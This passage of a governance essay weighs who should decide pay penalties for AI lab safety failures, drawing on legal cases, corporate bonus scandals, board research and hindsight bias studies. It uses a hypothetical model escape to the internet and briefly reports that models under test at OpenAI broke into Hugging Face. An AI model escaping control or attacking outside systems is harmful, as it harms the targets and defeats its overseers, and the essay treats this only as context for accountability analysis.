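Twelve managers challenged the order and won in 2025. The Federal Administrative Court held that the bonuses were contractual claims, which the Swiss constitution protects as property. Article 10a of the Banking Act let the government restrict pay while a bank was receiving state aid. The court read this as allowing the government to suspend bonuses but not cancel them permanently. All the aid had ended by 11 August 2023.

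The court also observed that neither the ministry nor UBS had shown that any of the twelve had caused excessive risks through their own wrongdoing. None of them had sat on the executive board. Proof of wrongdoing wasn't legally required, because the Banking Act's pay measures were not punishments for misconduct. In effect, the government had cut people's pay according to their rank.

In October 2026 the Federal Supreme Court reversed the ruling on appeal by the government and UBS. La Télé's *Le TF confirme la suppression des bonus chez Credit Suisse comme légale* (2026) reports that the court found Article 10a a sufficient legal basis. The judges thought it unacceptable for public money to fund bonuses for the period in which the crisis developed, even if the loans were later repaid. Michael Heim welcomed the outcome in Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026) and reported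 that the judges faulted the lower court for reading the law too narrowly and disregarding legislators' intent.

The Swiss government had a large financial interest in the bank it was disciplining, because it had guaranteed 100 billion francs of possible losses, according to Blick's *Keller-Sutter durfte CS-Bankern die Boni streichen* (2026). UBS, which fought the case alongside the ministry, presumably saved money too. A government that owned part of an AI lab, or relied on it for defence work, could have a similar conflict of interest.

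Cutting pay by rank is quick, and officials don't have to prove who knew what. But it is unfair to a senior manager who argued against the decision that caused the failure. The Swiss courts accepted such cuts as a condition of public support, so the case would be a poor precedent for penalising staff at an AI lab that had received no such support.

### Fixing the amount: Rule 10D-1

A government can also write rules that leave almost no discretion. In October 2022 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, adopted Rule 10D-1. Stock exchanges must now require listed companies to have policies for recovering certain incentive pay, as Goodwin's *SEC Adopts Final Rules Requiring Disclosure and Recovery of Erroneously Awarded Incentive-Based* (2022) explains. The rule covers executives' pay after an accounting restatement (a correction to a company's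 published accounts), so it does not cover safety failures or ordinary engineers.

Suppose a chief executive received a $2 million bonus for reaching a profit target, and the company then found that it had overstated its profits. On the corrected figures, the bonus would have been $1.4 million. The company must recover the other $600,000. Marsh, an insurance broker, notes that this applies even if the executive was not indirectly responsible for the error.

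The SEC reasoned that executives "should not be entitled to retain" pay they received because of materially misreported figures (quoted in the law firm blog Cooley PubCo, 2022). On this view, the extra $600,000 never properly belonged to the chief executive, so the board has no grounds to let the executive keep any of it. Directors can choose how to recover the money, for example by cancelling unvested pay. But they cannot settle for less than the full amount unless recovery is impracticable, according to JD Supra's *What You Need to Know About the SEC's Final Clawback Rules*. Recovery is impracticable, for example, when outside help would cost more than the company would get back.

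The commissioners approved the rule by three votes to two. Peirce (2022), who voted against it, argued that directors should decide whom a policy covers and when recovery is worth the effort. She thought state law already obliged them to use that discretion properly.

Her objection is stronger for safety failures. An accountant can recalculate a bonus using the correct profits, but no similar calculation exists for an engineer whose model escaped. A regulator would have to pick an amount in advance, such as 20% of unvested shares whenever a model reaches the internet without permission. A ten-second connection would then carry the same penalty as a week of unsupervised access, and managers would have a strong incentive to classify an escape as something else.

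Rule 10D-1 also wouldn't cover most AI lab pay, because it applies only to pay that depends on a financial measure, such as profit or the share price. Most lab employees' shares vest over time if they stay in the job. Anthropic came under the rule when it listed on Nasdaq in November 2026, and being a controlled company doesn't exempt it, but the rule still doesn't cover ordinary shares that vest this way.

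A fixed rule might still work for a few clear duties. A lab could impose a set penalty on any executive who fails to answer a written safety warning within five days, since anyone can check whether the executive replied.

### What AI regulators can do now

None of the main AI laws in Europe, California or New York gives a regulator power over an individual employee's pay. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to the subject. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

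Signatories to the safety chapter promise to promote a healthy risk culture. The code lists several signs of such a culture, including incentives and enough independence for staff who assess and reduce risks. These are meant to discourage excessive risk-taking and encourage unbiased assessments. A lab could reasonably cite paying its evaluators in cash, or adopting a malus clause for careless approvals, as evidence that it was keeping the promise.

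But the code does not require pay penalties or specify who should decide them. The European Commission can fine a company that breaks the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but it cannot order the company to recover the money from the manager responsible.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state. Fines again fall on the company, and can reach $1 million per violation. The maximum fine on a lab for one violation is therefore no more than the engineer in the invented case could lose. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties, with fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

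SB 53 limits pay penalties in one way. A lab may not retaliate against employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents when they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. Cancelling such an employee's shares because of the report would probably be illegal. A pay penalty scheme would have to distinguish a real safety failure from a report that embarrassed the company.

President Trump's June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary framework for government review of advanced models. The order explicitly does not authorise "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out. Just Security argues that the president could not have created a licensing system without authority from Congress. The same reasoning would apply at least as strongly to a federal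 power to cancel private employees' shares. It isn't clear that any of the AI bills introduced in Congress in 2026 would create such a power.

### Delay, expertise and capture

Public proceedings take a long time, partly because they give people a proper chance to defend themselves. The tribunal ruled on Staley three years and seven months after he resigned. The Credit Suisse managers waited almost three and a half years for a final decision. In 2010, Congress ordered the SEC to write its clawback rule, which the SEC proposed in 2015 and adopted in 2022.

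If an employee's shares vest evenly over four years, nearly 90% will have vested after three years and seven months, leaving little for malus to cancel. Barclays avoided this by freezing Staley's awards, and the Swiss ministry's interim order shows that a government can also act within days. But an innocent engineer with $2 million of frozen shares might wait more than three years to be cleared. A lab could release part of the shares after a year unless the regulator had found a case to answer.

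Regulators would struggle to hire people who understand AI testing, because there are few of them and a government could not come close to matching what the labs pay. This matters less when the question is whether a chief executive read a safety warning and kept the deadline anyway, because an investigator mostly needs the legal power to demand messages to find that out. The FCA established its case against Staley largely with emails.

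Industry can also capture a regulator, meaning that its officials come to serve the companies they oversee. Officials may depend on a lab to explain its own systems, or hope to work there later for many times their salary. Companies also lobby over pay rules. Center On Executive Compensation's *SEC Finalizes Clawback Rules* records that the SEC cited the business group's letters 30 times and agreed to let boards choose how to recover pay. The concession was fairly modest, because executives still owe the same amount, but it suggests that people whose shares were at stake would take an interest in the detailed wording of an AI pay rule.

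### Political pressure

A regulator can be financially independent of a lab and still answer to a politician who has strong opinions about that lab. The American government's treatment of Anthropic in June 2026 shows how this could go wrong.

The Commerce Department told Anthropic to get government approval before letting foreign nationals use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this an unprecedented use of export control law, which governs transfers of sensitive technology to foreigners. Anthropic withdrew the models from public access on 12 June and restored them on 1 July.

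The legal basis was doubtful. The department might have had a stronger one if it had listed the models as controlled technology. But the category for AI model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) was to come from a Biden-era rule that Trump's Commerce Department had rescinded in May 2025, according to an essay in the Harvard Law Review.

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, called the order a "standardless export letter" based on disputed technical facts and personality conflicts. Anthropic was also fighting a Pentagon blacklisting in court at the time. Officials had real concerns about Mythos's ability to help hackers, so none of this proves that the government acted out of spite. But without a published standard, outsiders could not tell whether the government would have treated a friendlier company the same way.

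The government then asked OpenAI to stagger its release of GPT-5.6, according to reports cited by the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). By October the government still had not published its review framework. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) treats the result as a licensing system in practice and lists basic matters that remained unclear, including which models the framework covers and who has been allowed to see it. The advocacy group Protect Democracy had sued in September for information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

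Power over pay would be even easier to abuse than power over models. When the government forces a company to withdraw a product, customers notice and complain. An order cancelling $5 million of one executive's shares would hurt few people, and many voters might enjoy it. Blick reported the Credit Suisse ruling as a personal victory for the Swiss finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter. An official could also threaten a penalty privately and never impose it, leaving no decision for a court to review.

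Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued for letting the government block dangerous models, but with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". For pay penalties, that would mean at least published criteria, written reasons, a right to go to court and a ban on politicians intervening in individual cases. The Barclays case had most of these safeguards, while the order against Anthropic had few. If a country can't provide them, I would rather its regulator establish the facts and let someone else set the amount of the penalty.

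### The engineer's case before a regulator

Under current law, the lab in the invented case might not have to report the incident to California. SB 53 treats loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and this model may have done no harm. The law separately covers models that deceive their developers to get around controls, but here an engineer's change let the model out.

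A government that followed the Swiss approach could act quickly once it knew about the failure. It would cancel all of the chief executive's unpaid awards. The manager would lose a quarter of theirs if they were two levels below the top executives, and the engineer would probably be too junior to lose anything. A manager one level below the top executives would lose half, even if they were the person who gave the warning.

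If the penalty were fixed at 20% of executives' unvested shares, officials would not need to investigate the warning. A chief executive with $10 million of unvested shares would lose $2 million, and one whose shares had all vested would lose nothing.

A regulator with the FCA's powers could instead demand the lab's messages and publish a finding that the chief executive had read the warning and kept the deadline. The lab's remuneration committee would freeze all three people's shares until the finding was published, then decide the penalties. The directors could not easily claim ignorance, and a small cut for the chief executive would look bad beside a $1 million penalty for the engineer.

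They would still have to make that cut themselves. Barclays cancelled Staley's shares almost two years after he left, whereas the lab's chief executive would still be running the company.

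## Whether a body will rule against the people who run the company

The hardest test for any deciding body is a case against somebody who still runs the company.

People who favour trustees, outside panels or regulators expect members to be more willing to rule against executives when they own no shares and the chief executive cannot remove them. Sceptics reply that directors who pass every formal test of independence still go easy on chief executives, and that trustees would probably do the same under enough pressure.

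### A model of one member's choice

A simple model makes the disagreement easier to follow. It is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose a member of the deciding body knows that the chief executive deserves a penalty but cares only about their own money. The member will vote for the penalty only if

pL > E + R

- p is the chance that someone later exposes a wrongful decision to clear the chief executive.
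- L is what that exposure would cost the member, for example in lawsuits and lost directorships.
- E is the loss the member expects on their own shares if the body imposes the penalty.
- R is the expected cost of losing the seat, meaning the chance of losing it multiplied by what it is worth.

A director might own $1.66 million of the company's shares and see a 60% chance that a penalty would lower the share price by 10%, which makes E about $100,000. If the director also sees a 40% chance of losing a seat worth $600,000 in future fees, R is $240,000. Penalising the chief executive therefore has an expected cost of $340,000. Clearing the chief executive carries a 10% chance of exposure, which would cost the director $1 million, so the expected cost is $100,000. The director clears the chief executive because that has the lower expected cost.

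For a trustee with no shares and a secure seat, E is zero and R is $20,000. Clearing the chief executive still has an expected cost of $100,000, so the trustee votes for the penalty.

The table adds two members who fall between them. The last column shows how likely exposure would have to be for each member to vote for the penalty.

| Member | E | R | E + R | Chance of exposure needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
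| Director with shares and an insecure seat | $100,000 | $240,000 | $340,000 | Over 34% |
| Director with no shares and an insecure seat | $0 | $240,000 | $240,000 | Over 24% |
| Director with shares and a secure seat | $100,000 | $20,000 | $120,000 | Over 12% |
| Trustee with no shares and a secure seat | $0 | $20,000 | $20,000 | Over 2% |

With these numbers, neither selling the shares nor securing the seat would be enough on its own, but one of them might be if the numbers were different. For example, if R were only $40,000, a director who sold their shares would vote for the penalty even without a secure seat.

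For safety staff, R could include a salary and millions of dollars of unvested equity. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, and whatever its reasons were, the researchers' former colleagues now have cause to think R is high.

### Why the engineer is easier to blame

The body faces almost none of these problems when it penalises a junior employee, because the decision would probably stay private and the employee has no influence over who sits on the board.

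Blaming the engineer may even help the director who wants to clear the chief executive. Once a company has an explanation for an incident, fewer people look for another. If a $1 million penalty for the engineer reduced the chance of exposure from 10% to 5%, it would save the director $50,000 in expected costs.

The trustee has already voted to penalise the chief executive, so has no such motive. But the trustee loses very little by being wrong about the engineer, who may have no way to publicise a mistake. Owning no shares and having a secure seat make a member more willing to penalise a leader, but not more careful with everyone else.

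### What the model leaves out

Many directors would do their duty at some cost to themselves, and the model leaves this out. It also assumes the member knows who is at fault. Real members are usually unsure, and someone with $340,000 at stake may sincerely find the evidence against the chief executive weak.

Members also vote as a group. A director who dissents alone could lose their seat without changing the result, but one who joins a unanimous vote is harder to single out for revenge.

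Directors can also gain financially from a reputation for toughness. Levit and Malenko (2014), in *The Labor Market for Directors and Externalities in Corporate Governance*, built a theoretical model of directors who want seats on other boards. In the model, directors win more invitations by being friendly to shareholders if companies are generally well governed, and to managers if they are not, so strong governance tends to get stronger and weak governance weaker. A director known for penalising a chief executive might be in demand where shareholders choose the board, but not where founders do.

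The chief executive might also threaten to resign and take the staff with them, as nearly happened at OpenAI in November 2023. Their departure would hurt the whole company, so even a trustee with nothing personal at stake would have to consider the threat. A trustee's seat is also only as secure as the rules that protect it, and at Anthropic the founders and employees together can apparently override those rules.

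Finally, E could be negative. Shareholders may want a penalty, and the share price may suffer more if the directors refuse to impose one.

### Transocean's safety bonuses

Transocean owned the Deepwater Horizon, the rig that exploded in April 2010 while drilling for BP. Nine of the eleven workers who died were Transocean employees. The next spring, the company called 2010 its best year ever for safety and awarded its top five executives bonuses totalling $898,282, according to *Transocean’s safety-bonus buffoonery* (Barr, 2011).

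Transocean (2011) explained the calculation in a November letter to the SEC. A quarter of each target bonus depended on safety, split equally between the rate of injuries and a score for how severe incidents were or could have been. Each death added 30 points to the severity score. Incidents across the fleet totaled 7,133 points that year, so nine deaths accounted for less than 4%. The fleet narrowly missed its injury target and beat its severity target. Without any adjustment, the formula would have paid 115% of the target for safety.

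A compensation committee of three independent directors made the decision. It had its own pay consultant and could override the formula, but much of its evidence came from management. The managers responsible for each rig filled in the incident reports that set the severity scores, subject to review within the company. The chief executive, Steven Newman, recommended paying nothing for the injury half of the safety bonus. The committee agreed and left the severity half at 134%.

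That reduced each executive's bonus by about 12% of its target. Newman's target bonus equaled his $900,000 salary, so the cut was worth roughly $107,000 over a full year. In 2010, the same committee had awarded him long-term pay with a target value of $5.4 million. That November, seven months after the explosion, it gave three of the other executives retention awards worth about $2 million in total.

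The committee had made larger cuts in earlier years, when fewer people died. It paid no safety bonus in 2008, when two people died, and cancelled the executives' entire bonuses in 2009, when four died. Transocean (2011) acknowledged in an August letter that SEC staff had asked it to explain the difference. The company replied that the committee had cut the 2010 safety bonus because of the deaths, and that the executives had kept the company financially flexible in a difficult year. It did not directly explain why nine deaths had led to a smaller cut than four.

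One possible reason is that the company was facing lawsuits over the disaster, and cancelling every bonus might have looked like an admission of fault. An AI lab's directors could have the same worry after a serious accident, which would make them most reluctant to penalise leaders when the harm was greatest.

After widespread bad publicity, the executives said they would donate their safety bonuses to a fund for the victims' families, Dittrick reported in *Transocean executives to donate safety bonuses*. They gave more than $250,000, according to Offshore Energy's *USA: Transocean’s Executives Make Donations to Deepwater Horizon Memorial Fund*. They kept the rest of their bonuses, and the committee did not reverse its decision.

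Sceptics can point out that an independent committee followed the chief executive's suggestion about a bonus that was partly his own. But the cuts in 2008 and 2009, which came without a scandal on the scale of Deepwater Horizon, are evidence against the view that such committees never act.

### Rio Tinto and Juukan Gorge

In May 2020 the mining company Rio Tinto blew up two rock shelters at Juukan Gorge in Western Australia, part of a 46,000-year-old Aboriginal heritage site, while expanding an iron ore mine. The company had legal permission, and the blast cost shareholders little directly, so the case is somewhat like a near miss at an AI lab.

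Rio Tinto had one of its own independent directors, Michael L'Estrange, lead the review of the blasts at an Aboriginal site. The Australian Council of Superannuation Investors, which represents large pension funds, would have preferred an independent inquiry, according to BloombergQuint's *Top Rio Tinto Executives Lose Bonuses After Aboriginal Site Blasts*. The New Daily (2021) reported that L'Estrange received 46% on top of his annual director's fees for the work. Such extra pay is normal, but it came from Rio Tinto, whose executives he was judging.

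The review found no single cause. Rio Tinto announced in August that three executives would nonetheless lose their 2020 bonuses:

| Executive | Estimated bonus lost | Other penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Jean-Sébastien Jacques, chief executive | £1,701,000 | £1 million off a share award from 2016 |
| Simone Niven, head of corporate relations | £525,000 | None |
| Chris Salisbury, head of iron ore | A$1,106,000 | None |

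The board penalised three of its most senior managers rather than the people who set off the explosives, which is not what one would expect from the model. The chairman, Simon Thompson, said he looked forward to working with all three.

Less than three weeks later, all three were set to leave the company, although no new evidence about the blast had emerged. Thompson told Fortune (2020) that the company had spoken to about 75 investors and Indigenous leaders, and that many of them thought the penalties were too light.

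The pressure forced the executives out but did not increase their pay penalties. Rio Tinto let them keep their long-term share awards. City A.M.'s *Golden goodbye* reports that the remuneration committee treated them as "eligible" leavers because they had not caused the destruction deliberately or broken the law. Glass Lewis' *Shareholder Revolt at Rio Tinto Highlights Deepening Relationship Between ESG and Pay* (2021) reports that Jacques still received £7,224,000 for 2020, so the penalties cut his pay by roughly a quarter. Mining Weekly's *Investors oppose Rio Tinto pay report over rock shelter outrage* gives a total of £13.3 million under Australian accounting rules, which include share awards that have not yet vested.

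Shareholders objected again the next spring, voting 61.63% and 60.84% against Rio Tinto's two pay reports, which covered decisions the board had already made (Rio Tinto, 2021). Both votes were advisory, so they recovered no pay. But shareholders overwhelmingly approved a new policy that strengthened the board's power to use malus after an event that badly damages the company's reputation. More than a quarter of votes also opposed re-electing the director who had chaired the sustainability committee, though she kept her seat. Thompson had already said he would leave in 2022.

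The Rio Tinto case suggests that both E and R in the model can give a director reason not to be lenient. Investors were angry at the leniency shown there, and two directors' positions suffered.

But that depends on outside shareholders having real power. Anthropic's founders could win an advisory vote on pay even if every other shareholder opposed them. OpenAI's investors could complain privately, but OpenAI is a private company and doesn't hold a public vote on pay.

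### Microsoft and Satya Nadella's bonus

Microsoft is the only one of the three companies that builds AI, but its case concerned ordinary computer security. Hackers had broken into its systems several times, and a review body under the US Department of Homeland Security criticised its security culture. GeekWire reported that the company promised to tie part of its executives' pay to security.

The chief executive, Satya Nadella, then asked for a cut to his own cash bonus for the year to June 2024. He would have received $10.66 million on the company's usual measures, but the compensation committee approved $5.2 million, according to Malay Mail (2024). In a letter quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, the committee wrote that he had asked it to consider "departing from the established performance metrics" to reflect his personal accountability.

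A government body had documented the failures, but Microsoft's chief executive proposed the penalty. Nobody outside Microsoft can tell whether the committee would have acted without his request. He also chairs the board that the committee belongs to (Microsoft, *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting and Proxy Statement 2024*, 2024).

Nadella's total pay still rose by 63% to $79.1 million, mostly in shares, according to NBC Los Angeles. The $5.46 million cut was about 6% of what he would otherwise have received. It still had some value, because a chief executive who publicly accepts a penalty makes it easier for managers to penalise more junior employees. Microsoft also began considering security when it set ordinary employees' pay. But a scheme that relies on executives volunteering for penalties will not penalise a chief executive who denies having done anything wrong.

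None of the three companies used clawback. Transocean, Microsoft and Rio Tinto all reduced bonuses they had not yet awarded, and Rio Tinto also took £1 million from Jacques through malus. All three acted after the public knew about the failures. If a model briefly reached the internet and did no harm, the members of the deciding body might be the only people outside management who knew, and p would be much lower.

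### What Australian pay committees did

It is hard to count how often companies enforce discretionary clawbacks, because they rarely disclose that they considered one and decided against it. A regulator, though, can demand the committee's papers.

In 2017, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks, insurers and pension funds, read remuneration committees' papers and minutes, along with employment contracts and performance assessments. *Remuneration practices at large financial institutions* (2018) reports the findings, which cover about 280 senior roles at 12 institutions over three years.

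It found that committees rarely cut individual executives' pay. They preferred to reduce the current year's bonus, used malus in a few cases, and showed signs of considering clawback in only one. Only a small proportion of the institutions had clawback terms.

Several institutions had cut the pay of junior employees without always making a matching cut for the executive in charge. APRA thought this suggested "an inappropriate assignment of accountability". This pattern is the closest real evidence for the model's prediction about the engineer, though APRA did not investigate each incident to see who was at fault.

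All 12 committees had an appropriate structure, and every institution met the regulator's minimum rules on pay. But almost half the committees approved executives' pay based largely on a conversation and general assurances from the chief executive or the chief risk officer. In several cases the risk officer told the committee only that no significant problems had come up for the executives as a group. A committee at an AI lab could likewise rely on asking the head of safety once a year whether anything serious had happened.

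Bonus formulas also penalized bad risk management only lightly. Risk management counted for 14% of an executive's score on average, and some people with very poor risk ratings still got over 90% of their target bonus. At half the institutions, the chief risk officer had the same financial targets as other executives. The better committees met jointly with the board's risk committee and challenged the recommendations they received.

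These findings cover a small group of large institutions before a stricter Australian law on executives' accountability took effect in July 2018. They also do not show how many executives deserved a penalty, and a low rate of pay cuts would be fine if few did. But a committee that has heard only general assurances cannot know whether anyone deserved one. Such a committee lacks information more than courage, and stronger rules on directors' independence would do little to fix that.

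### Directors who joined after the chief executive

A director can be independent under stock exchange rules and still owe the seat to the chief executive. *Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) measures this "co-option" as the share of directors who joined the board after the chief executive took office.

As co-option increased, poor performance had less effect on whether the chief executive lost the job. Pay rose without becoming correspondingly more dependent on performance. The relationship held after accounting for the chief executive's time in office.

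Coles and colleagues also tried a stricter measure of independence that counted only independent directors who had joined before the chief executive. On a nine-member board with seven independent directors, the usual measure is 78%. If five of those seven joined after the chief executive, the stricter measure is 22%. The stricter measure better explained how effectively boards monitored their chief executives, which supports the sceptics' complaint about formal independence but also suggests that real independence matters.

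Later research is mostly consistent with this, but findings differ on whether co-option is harmful. Miah and Hasan (2025), in *How Co-Opted Boards Lead to Anti-Takeover Provisions*, linked it to higher pay for managers, worse financial performance and stronger defences against takeovers. *Two Decades of Board Co-Option Research*, a review of the field, cites evidence that co-opted directors make a chief executive's dismissal less likely. It also describes a more favourable view, that a chief executive who does not fear being sacked over one failure can take the risks that new products require. *The bright side of co‐opted boards* found that companies with more co-opted directors were more innovative.

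An AI lab needs some of that protection too. A chief executive should be able to spend $1 billion on a model that disappoints without losing any pay. But a board used to forgiving failed bets might also forgive a chief executive who ignored a safety warning to meet a deadline.

The measure also works badly at a company whose founder still runs it. Dario Amodei has led Anthropic since it began, so every outside director joined after him and would count as co-opted. Yet the trust, not the chief executive, elects a majority of the board. Co-option uses the date of a director's appointment as a rough substitute for who made it, and at Anthropic the date is a poor guide to that. This research therefore cannot settle whether the trust's directors are tougher than others.

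### What the studies cannot show

Directors aren't assigned to companies at random. A chief executive who performs well tends to stay longer, so more of the board will have joined under them. Such a chief executive may also deserve more patience after a bad year, so the board's restraint could be good judgement rather than loyalty. Researchers can adjust for measurable differences, such as time in office, but not for everything a board knows about its chief executive.

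The studies of boards also measured dismissals, pay and investment, not penalties for safety failures. A director who would not sack a chief executive over one bad year might still cancel $5 million of shares over an ignored warning. Or a board may find it easier to arrange a polite departure than to put a finding of fault in writing, and Rio Tinto's board did something similar.

The evidence also leaves out private decisions. A committee may quietly give an executive a smaller share award, or clear someone despite evidence that justified a penalty, and researchers would find no penalty to count in either case. The Transocean, Rio Tinto and Microsoft cases are well known because they caused scandals, so they are a poor guide to how committees usually behave.

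An AI lab could test its own pay penalties by randomly assigning half its cases to the remuneration committee and half to an outside panel, as in the Gujarat experiment, then comparing the results. Both bodies would need to receive the same kind of evidence. If the lab had 20 cases a year, with perhaps two or three involving an executive, it would take a long time to get a clear answer about whether the two bodies treat executives differently.

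A simpler step would be to record every case the deciding body considered, including those that ended without a penalty, with the rank of each person involved. If after three years the body had penalized 25 of the 40 engineers whose cases it considered but only one of the 12 executives, the directors would have to explain the difference. The gap alone would not prove bias, because the engineers might have made worse mistakes. To check, someone would have to reopen a sample of the files and judge the conduct again.

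## Who can tell a culpable lapse from bad luck

Anyone who judges an engineer's conduct has to know what careful work looked like at the time. The people who know this best mostly answer to the chief executive, and more independent outsiders usually know much less about testing models.

Technical knowledge isn't enough either, because people who know that something went wrong tend to overestimate how obvious the danger was beforehand, and experts often do too.

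### What the deciding body has to work out

To decide whether the engineer in the invented case was careless, the deciding body has to do four things:

1. Read the system logs. These show when the engineer approved the change and what the model did next. Members who can't read them have to trust somebody's summary.
2. Find out which rule applied on the day. Labs often rewrite their safety rules, and the current version may forbid something that the earlier one allowed.
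3. Judge what a competent engineer would have foreseen. This takes experience of similar work, ideally at more than one lab.
4. Trace decisions across teams. The engineer may have relied on a colleague who had checked the test environment without knowing what the new model could do.

A lawyer could establish which rule applied, and an experienced investigator could trace decisions through messages without understanding much of the software. Judging what someone should have foreseen is harder. *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) sets out a formula that American courts often use, in which a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the harm from an accident multiplied by the accident's probability.

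Suppose an extra check would have cost the lab $50,000 in delay, and the model's escape would cost it $5 million. The check was worth doing if the chance of an escape was above 1%. An engineer who had good reason to put the chance at 0.5% acted sensibly in skipping the check, even though the model then escaped. A panel that puts the chance at 3% after the escape will find the same engineer careless.

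### Experiments on judging after the event

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. He told some of them that one of the outcomes had occurred, though often it hadn't. Those students showed what psychologists call hindsight bias, rating that outcome 10.8 percentage points more likely, on average, than students who had heard no outcome. When he asked other students who had been told an outcome to answer as if they didn't know it, the gap was still 9.2 points.

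Later results vary. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a record of attempts to replicate the work, lists one success with 890 people and two failures. One of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), tested 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a small overall effect (a correlation of 0.17), which depended partly on how familiar people were with the task.

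The effect was much larger in an experiment closer to a pay penalty case. Kamin and Rachlinski played 76 Stanford students a recording about a city with a new drawbridge. An operator on duty through the winter would cost $100,000 a year and could prevent a flood costing $1 million, so hiring one made sense only if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%. Some students heard the evidence as a planning hearing, and 24% of them would have hired the operator. Others heard it as a trial after a flood, and 58% of them found the city liable, even though the judge had told them to consider only what the city could have known beforehand.

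The participants were students deciding alone, and Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that a trial may make people more inclined to assign blame than a planning meeting does. But an AI lab's penalty hearing would have the same effect as a trial.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, studied the related mistake of judging a decision by its result even when the odds are known. They asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. The average rating was 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when the patient died, although the students knew everything the physician knew when deciding. Across seven such pairs, success raised the rating by an average of 0.70 points. The sample was tiny, but a later online replication with 692 people also found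 the bias.

The two biases could have opposite effects after a near miss. Knowing the model escaped makes the escape look predictable, while knowing it did no harm makes approving the change look less serious. A committee might take $300,000 from an engineer whose model damaged a hospital's computers and nothing from one who approved the same change but whose model only read a few web pages.

However, Baron and Hershey point out that a bad outcome can be fair evidence of what the decision-maker knew, especially if the decision-maker has a reason to hide it. A committee that can't get the engineer's messages may have little other evidence. The more it can learn about what the engineer knew, the less weight it should give to the outcome.

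### Why experts make the same mistake

Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, took 21 anaesthesia cases and wrote a second version of each, changing only how badly the patient was hurt. Experienced anaesthesiologists were about 30% more likely to call the care substandard when the injury was severe.

Legal training doesn't reliably prevent hindsight bias. Oeberst and Goeckenjan tested 84 German judges in a study summarised in Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*. Judges who knew about the harm thought it more foreseeable and were more likely to find negligence. Strohmaier, Pluut and colleagues (2020) found in *Hindsight bias and outcome bias in judging directors’ liability* that legal professionals also judged a company director more harshly when they knew the company had gone bankrupt.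 But the researchers note that earlier evidence on judges was mixed. In one experiment, judges assessing whether the police had grounds for a search ignored what the search had found.

Expertise may not help, partly because hindsight bias seems to come from careful thinking rather than haste. When people try to explain an event, they pick out the facts that led to it and neglect those that suggested a different outcome. An engineer who spends three weeks working out how a model escaped is doing this, and may finish with a clear chain of causes that nobody could have seen beforehand.

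In *Peer reviewer agreement for major anesthetic mishaps* (1988), 42 anaesthesiologists reviewed 48 reports of accidents and agreed more than chance would explain on whether the care was appropriate and whether someone had made an error. This is encouraging for any lab that wants consistent decisions, but reviewers who agree could still be wrong, because people who all know an accident happened can share the same bias.

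### Remedies that researchers have tried

Fischhoff's *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) concludes that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect in general. In a third version of the drawbridge experiment, the judge reminded students about hindsight and asked them to imagine how events could have turned out differently, and 56% still found the city liable.

Having people write down reasons why events could have turned out differently has worked better, though Kamin and Rachlinski knew of no method that completely removed hindsight bias. A lab could require each member of a deciding body to list three such reasons before voting. In the engineer's case, one reason might be that the same type of change had caused no trouble in 40 earlier tests.

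Asking for two separate estimates also looks promising. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people who knew the outcome gave it an average probability of 58.85%. When they were then asked to estimate it as if they did not know the outcome, the average fell to 49.22%.

The most thorough remedy is to hide the outcome. Some legal scholars have proposed splitting trials so that jurors judge the defendant's conduct before they learn what happened, but it is hard to keep a jury from guessing there was an accident. Oeberst and Goeckenjan suggest hiding the outcome only from expert witnesses, who would receive just the information the defendant had at the time. They concede this can't work in a famous case.

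In American law, the business judgment rule limits company directors' liability for decisions that turned out badly. Directors deciding whether to penalise an engineer could fairly offer similar protection, for example by ruling out a penalty for anyone who followed the written procedure and disclosed the risks they knew about.

### What the Hugging Face investigation can and cannot show

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's inquiry into the break-in is the best public example of how an AI lab investigates a serious failure. The company worked with outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, and told Fortune (2026) that its Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the review. It also gave access to three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI and the outside researchers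 published their reports on 26 August, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

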